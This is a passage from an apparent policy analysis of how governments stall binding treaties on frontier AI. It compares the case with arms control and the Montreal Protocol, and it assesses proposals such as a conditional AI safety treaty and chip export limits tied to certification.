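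These calculations extend a trend beyond what anyone has measured well. METR estimated in 2026 that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it warned that estimates above that length are unreliable with its current tasks. The tasks come mostly from software and related fields, and a 50 per cent success rate is too low for much real work. The result also depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. With METR's 89-day figure, the horizon would grow nearly 300 times in two years.

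The choice of unit also affects how fast progress seems. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one index, and in September 2026 it reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate the score rises 28 points in two years, which sounds far less dramatic than a 64-fold increase but describes much the same progress.

A model that can work alone for 64 times as long does not cause 64 times as much harm, because harm also depends on who has access, what safeguards the developer uses, how well possible targets defend themselves and whether anyone tries to misuse the model. Some of these factors may improve during a delay, and later negotiators may know better which tests work. But a delay also gives companies and governments time to establish practices and make investments that a treaty would then have to undo. Cihon and his co-authors warn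 that slow rule-making lets the leading actors set up their own arrangements.

### How frontier AI differs from the arms cases

| Feature | Arms cases | Frontier AI | Effect on stalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading states | Many countries made landmines; nine have nuclear weapons | Most leading developers are in the United States and China | Easier for those two, harder for others |
| Key supplies | Fissile material is hard to make; mines need only common materials | A few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips | Mixed |
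| Who builds it | Governments, or companies supplying them | Mainly private companies with civilian customers | Mixed |
| Verification | Established for nuclear material and chemical weapons; disputed for germ weapons | Methods still developing | Easier |
| Domestic law | Usually binds a state's own forces and exporters | Can bind foreign companies that sell in the market | Harder |

Because only a few states lead in frontier AI, each has more power to block an agreement by holding out than it would over a weapon that many countries make. But a useful agreement might need only a few signatures, and a government outside the leading group would struggle to stall talks between the United States and China.

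The sources disagree about whether AI has a physical bottleneck. Roberts et al. say it lacks one like that which makes nuclear material controllable, while Cihon et al. describe computing power as highly concentrated. Both are partly right. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips, most of which TSMC makes in Taiwan, so inspectors could watch a limited number of factories and data centres. But anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it, and better methods can reduce the number of chips needed.

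The few states that control chips can also impose conditions without a treaty, and doing so can damage talks. Roberts and his co-authors report that a Chinese delegate told the UN Security Council in 2023 that American export controls undermined the prospects for cooperation on AI. China could give the same reason for refusing a treaty, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the objection was real or a pretext.

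Private ownership gives governments another reason to hesitate. The United States cited pharmaceutical companies' secrets when it rejected the protocol on biological weapons, and it could raise the same objection about model weights. Companies can also favour some forums over others. Cihon and his co-authors noted that leading AI firms joined the OECD's expert group but did not seem to give UN meetings the same priority. Yet private developers can agree to testing before their governments do, as ten companies did in the Paris Call. This makes it harder for a government to argue that its industry could not accept a testing requirement.

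Uncertain verification is probably the difference that most helps a stalling government. Such a government can ask for better verification methods at every stage, and the request will often be reasonable. Leicht thinks researchers have made real progress in showing that verification is technically possible, but not in making it trustworthy to governments that suspect each other of cheating.

Domestic law works most strongly against stalling, because willing governments can still act when a treaty is blocked. States that opposed landmines could not legislate for the American army, but the EU can set conditions for any company that sells AI in its market, wherever it is based. However, national law may also weaken demand for a treaty, since a government can claim that its own rules are enough. National law gives no right to inspect a laboratory abroad, and it does not cover models that a company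 keeps for its own use in another country. A state that stalls a treaty would mainly be protecting those laboratories and models from outside rules.

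## What could make a binding agreement harder to stall?

Governments that want a binding rule can choose procedures and treaty clauses that give a reluctant state fewer chances to hold it up. Negotiators have used five such devices in earlier treaties. Two detailed proposals for frontier AI use some of them but rest on opposite assumptions about whether China would take part.

### Deadlines, votes and ratifications

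A negotiating mandate can set a deadline for the text and let delegates vote if they cannot reach consensus. In 2021 the General Assembly gave the drafters of the UN cybercrime convention such a mandate, with the text due during the Assembly's 78th session, which ended in September 2024. The drafters did not finish at their planned final session in February 2024, but they agreed on the text that August. A deadline alone can help a stalling state, which only has to wait for it to pass, but the possibility of a vote makes waiting riskier.

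For frontier AI, the Assembly would have to open negotiations with both features. Its resolution would also have to specify a treaty as the outcome, because a committee told to explore options could meet its deadline by producing only a report. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports a similar idea for framework conventions from the legal scholars Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos. Maas and Villalobos would list the planned protocols at the start, with a timetable for negotiating each. That would make it harder for a state to accept the framework and then put off every protocol.

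Negotiators can also let a treaty enter into force after a modest number of ratifications, without requiring any particular state to ratify. Amendments to the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, by default need ratification by two-thirds of its parties, but negotiators set the threshold for the early amendments at 20 ratifications, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). The Copenhagen amendment of 1992 was in force by 1994. Under the two-thirds rule, it would still not have been in force in September 1997, when it had 72 ratifications and would have needed 109 from the protocol's 163 parties.

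The original Montreal Protocol could enter into force only after 11 ratifications from states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. American industry used about a third of the world's CFCs, the main chemicals covered, so the United States came close to having a veto. A similar clause based on computing power would probably give the United States a veto over an AI treaty. Requiring only a set number of ratifications would avoid this, but the treaty could then enter into force without any state that hosts a leading developer.

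### Starting with a small group

In 1985 Belgium, France, West Germany, Luxembourg and the Netherlands agreed at Schengen to abolish checks at their shared borders. They did this outside the European Community because some other members, notably Britain, did not want it. The five wrote the rules, and states that joined later had to accept them. Most EU countries now belong. But even with so few countries involved at the start, the first borders did not open until 1995.

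A small group on frontier AI would need members that host developers or control something developers depend on, such as chips or a large market. It would also need to be easier to join than the Council of Europe's AI convention, where any party can block an outside state from joining. A better membership clause would admit any state that accepts the duties and inspections.

### The Montreal Protocol's trade clause

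Many environmental treaties limit trade with states that stay outside them, as *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023) explains. The Montreal Protocol introduced its limits in stages, set out in UNEP's *Article 4*. Members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the protocol's entry into force, and later had to ban exports to them. Members also had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, and stop importing those from non-members. Finally, they had to consider banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, including many electronic products.

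A non-member could keep trading if it supplied data showing that it complied with the controls and the members confirmed this. Under the amended text published by UNEP, a state that has not accepted the controls on a chemical counts as a non-member for trade in that chemical.

South Korea is the best evidence that the clause persuaded states to join. It made 36 per cent of the chemicals it used in 1989 and 52 per cent in 1990, so it could probably have become self-sufficient. But its electronics exports were worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and the clause threatened its access to American and European markets. It joined in 1992. The following year, the members decided that they could not feasibly ban goods that were made with the chemicals but did not contain them, because inspectors often could not detect how a manufacturer had cleaned a circuit board. The threat may therefore have influenced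 South Korea even though the members could not have carried it out.

India and China held out for money. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined the Montreal Protocol before 1990, when the members agreed to create a fund to cover their extra costs. The fund started with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million to cover India and China, and membership then grew quickly. The trade clause had been in the text since 1987, so the timing suggests that the fund mattered more to many of these countries. But the OECD concluded that nobody could separate the two effects, and noted that the clause became stronger as the market outside the protocol shrank. South Korea also had other reasons to join, including technical help. According to Brack, the negotiators later disagreed about whether the clause was mainly meant to attract members or to stop factories from moving to non-members.

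The protocol also gave developing countries ten more years to comply, and China's consumption of the main chemicals nearly doubled between 1986 and 1994. A ten-year delay would defeat the purpose of a rule on frontier AI, so an AI treaty would have to offer something else, such as chips, access to models or help with testing.

Trade limits on AI would face the same detection problem. Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips, and a regulator can bar an untested model from its market, but nobody could reliably identify every product designed with that model's help.

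### Duties that wait for other states

A state may be willing to accept a limit only if its rival does too. A treaty can allow for this by delaying the state's duties until other named states have joined. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean, delayed each state's duties until every country in the region had ratified it and the nuclear powers, among others, had accepted related protocols. But each state could waive these conditions for itself. Most did, so the treaty took effect among them within about two years. By contrast, the test ban treaty can't take effect for any state until all 44 states on its list have ratified it.

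Brazil ratified in 1968 but did not waive the conditions until 1994. For 26 years it could present itself as a supporter of the ban without having to carry it out, and for part of that time it ran a secret nuclear programme.

Suppose a government gains 3 if it and its rival both accept a limit on AI, loses 5 if it alone accepts, and gets 0 if neither does. If it has to commit first, it should do so only if it thinks its rival is more than 62.5 per cent likely to follow. If its duties begin only once the rival has also ratified, it loses nothing by ratifying early. Cheating then becomes the main risk. If the government also loses 5 when the rival secretly cheats, the limit is worthwhile only if the chance of cheating is below 37.5 per cent.

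A binding agreement on frontier AI would have to name the United States and China, and each would need a way to check that the other was complying. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes one such agreement, in which states add verification features to their AI chips. A state that broke the rules or refused to show that it was complying would expect the others to stop complying too.

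Such an agreement may not stay stable for long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rivals. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, and the other has less time to respond. In one example, the two could sustain the pause for 18.9 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extended this to 31.8 months. These figures depend on the example's assumptions, but they suggest that cheaper verification could give negotiators useful extra time.

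### The conditional AI safety treaty

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, proposed a "conditional AI safety treaty" in TIME in 2024. The treaty would be conditional on a finding of danger, not on another state's acceptance. Scholefield, Martin and Barten developed the idea in 2025.

Public AI safety institutes would set and revise a threshold for training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. They would test models above the threshold during development, with access to the models' inner workings. If they found an unacceptable risk from misuse, malfunction or loss of human control, the developer's government would have to ensure that the developer paused. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and risk management. The treaty would ideally cover military models too.

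Scholefield and colleagues would combine several verification methods, including inspections, satellite images, energy data, customs and financial records, and reports from cloud companies. Devices that track chips and their activity would need more research. The treaty is premised on both the United States and China joining. According to the TIME article, each will want to verify the other's compliance once they have signed.

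The trigger is the hardest part to make work. The article would let developers continue if they could show that the yearly risk of losing control was below, for example, one in 50,000. But Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that tests cannot yet show that a model is safe. They also expect that institutes may get full access only to models built in their own countries, so the American and Chinese governments would have to trust results from each other's institutes. Their recommendations do not cover disagreements between institutes. If both institutes had to agree before a pause, each government could block it through its own.

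The treaty's list of provisions also has no voting or ratification rule, so the treaty would need some of the other devices to be hard to stall. A clause delaying its duties until both powers had joined would suit it well, since it depends on both.

### Chips for certified states

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes starting with a small group of states and using trade limits. An international agency would set safety standards and monitor whether states met them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to states that the agency had not certified. The model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states without IAEA safeguards.

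Belfield thinks the chip agreement needs only a small group of countries, because the key companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a state cannot rely on a stockpile for long.

Verification would begin with a registry of chips and their owners, which could initially rely on reports from six companies. Auditors would then make random checks. Later chips could confirm their own location by answering a coded signal, since a chip that took too long to reply would probably be farther away than its owner claimed. Belfield assumes that frontier training will keep needing large, visible clusters of chips, and accepts that the scheme would be much less appealing if better methods removed that need.

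Belfield's scheme relies on American leadership and, unlike the conditional treaty, does not depend on China. Belfield considers an agency without China more likely because of general rivalry, Chinese objections to export controls and Western fears of espionage.

### Three objections

A group that excludes China could push China to build a rival system, and WAICO already gives it an organisation to build on. Belfield admits that the scheme could increase tension but replies that existing export controls already cut China off from advanced chips, while certification would offer a way to regain access. That answer is reasonable only if China trusts the certifying agency, which is unlikely if China's rivals run it. The Montreal Protocol's exemption for non-members that comply suggests a partial remedy, in which a state could accept the same checks and get the chips without joining its rivals'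 organisation. Other proposals would be more confrontational. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition that restricts some AI research among its members and uses export controls mainly against states outside.

Trade limits also work only if the members control the supply. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each item on a list of nuclear-related goods has 6 to 59 makers. In 2024 Belfield judged that there was little chip smuggling and that China was years or decades from making its own supply. The scheme is weaker if smuggling has grown since then or if China is closer to self-sufficiency than Belfield expected.

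A bigger difficulty is that the United States is both a central chip supplier and the government that most openly rejects global rules. It can use chips to pressure other states, which have little ability to do the same in return. Belfield considers whether allies could gain influence over an American AI project by withholding chips and other resources. They would have some leverage, but those in East Asia rely on the United States for defence against China. States that want a treaty without the United States would have to rely mainly on access to their own markets for leverage.

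The third objection is that a rushed treaty could put a bad threshold into law. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set thresholds for regulation between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ calculations, a 10,000-fold range. By Belfield's figures, the lowest would cover GPT-2, which dates from 2019, while the highest is about half the number OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Even a well-chosen threshold would soon be wrong as training methods improve.

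The Montreal Protocol's negotiators wanted a text that could change with the science, according to the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*. In 1987 they agreed to halve the main CFCs by 1998. In 1992 the members decided to phase them out almost completely in developed countries by the end of 1995. Changes of this kind, called adjustments, bind every member after six months without new ratifications. A majority can legally adopt them, but in practice the members have used consensus. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

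An AI treaty could use the same method to change its training-compute threshold. But if the treaty made training compute the only measure, switching to another would require an amendment. Drafters could avoid this by letting a technical body change the measure too, but some governments might then refuse to join because they would not know in advance what duties they were accepting.

### Which stalling moves remain

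| Stalling move | Device that answers it | What the device cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the issue under consensus | A voting fallback, or a small first group | Bind the states that refuse |
| Open a rival track | None; benefits for members can make it less attractive | Stop states from founding or joining another body |
| Offer a voluntary substitute | None; trade limits can make it less attractive | Stop governments from preferring the code |
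| Narrow the mandate | Partly, a mandate that specifies a treaty and its subject | Help before enough states have voted for it |
| Obstruct procedure | A deadline with a vote, if it also covers procedure | Recover time already lost |
| Make entry into force depend on holdouts | A modest number of ratifications | Bring in the states that matter most |

A treaty can delay a state's duties until others join. This does not counter any of the six moves, and badly written conditions can give holdouts a new veto, but it can help outsiders judge a government's motives. When a government says it would accept testing if its rival did, others can offer it a treaty on those terms. If it refuses without raising a new objection to the text or the verification, its original reason becomes harder to believe.

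None of the devices keeps a member from leaving. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the 1991 nuclear arms treaty START let either side withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Verification cannot prevent that either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that good verification can encourage states to agree, but lists substantial political will among the things verification needs to work.
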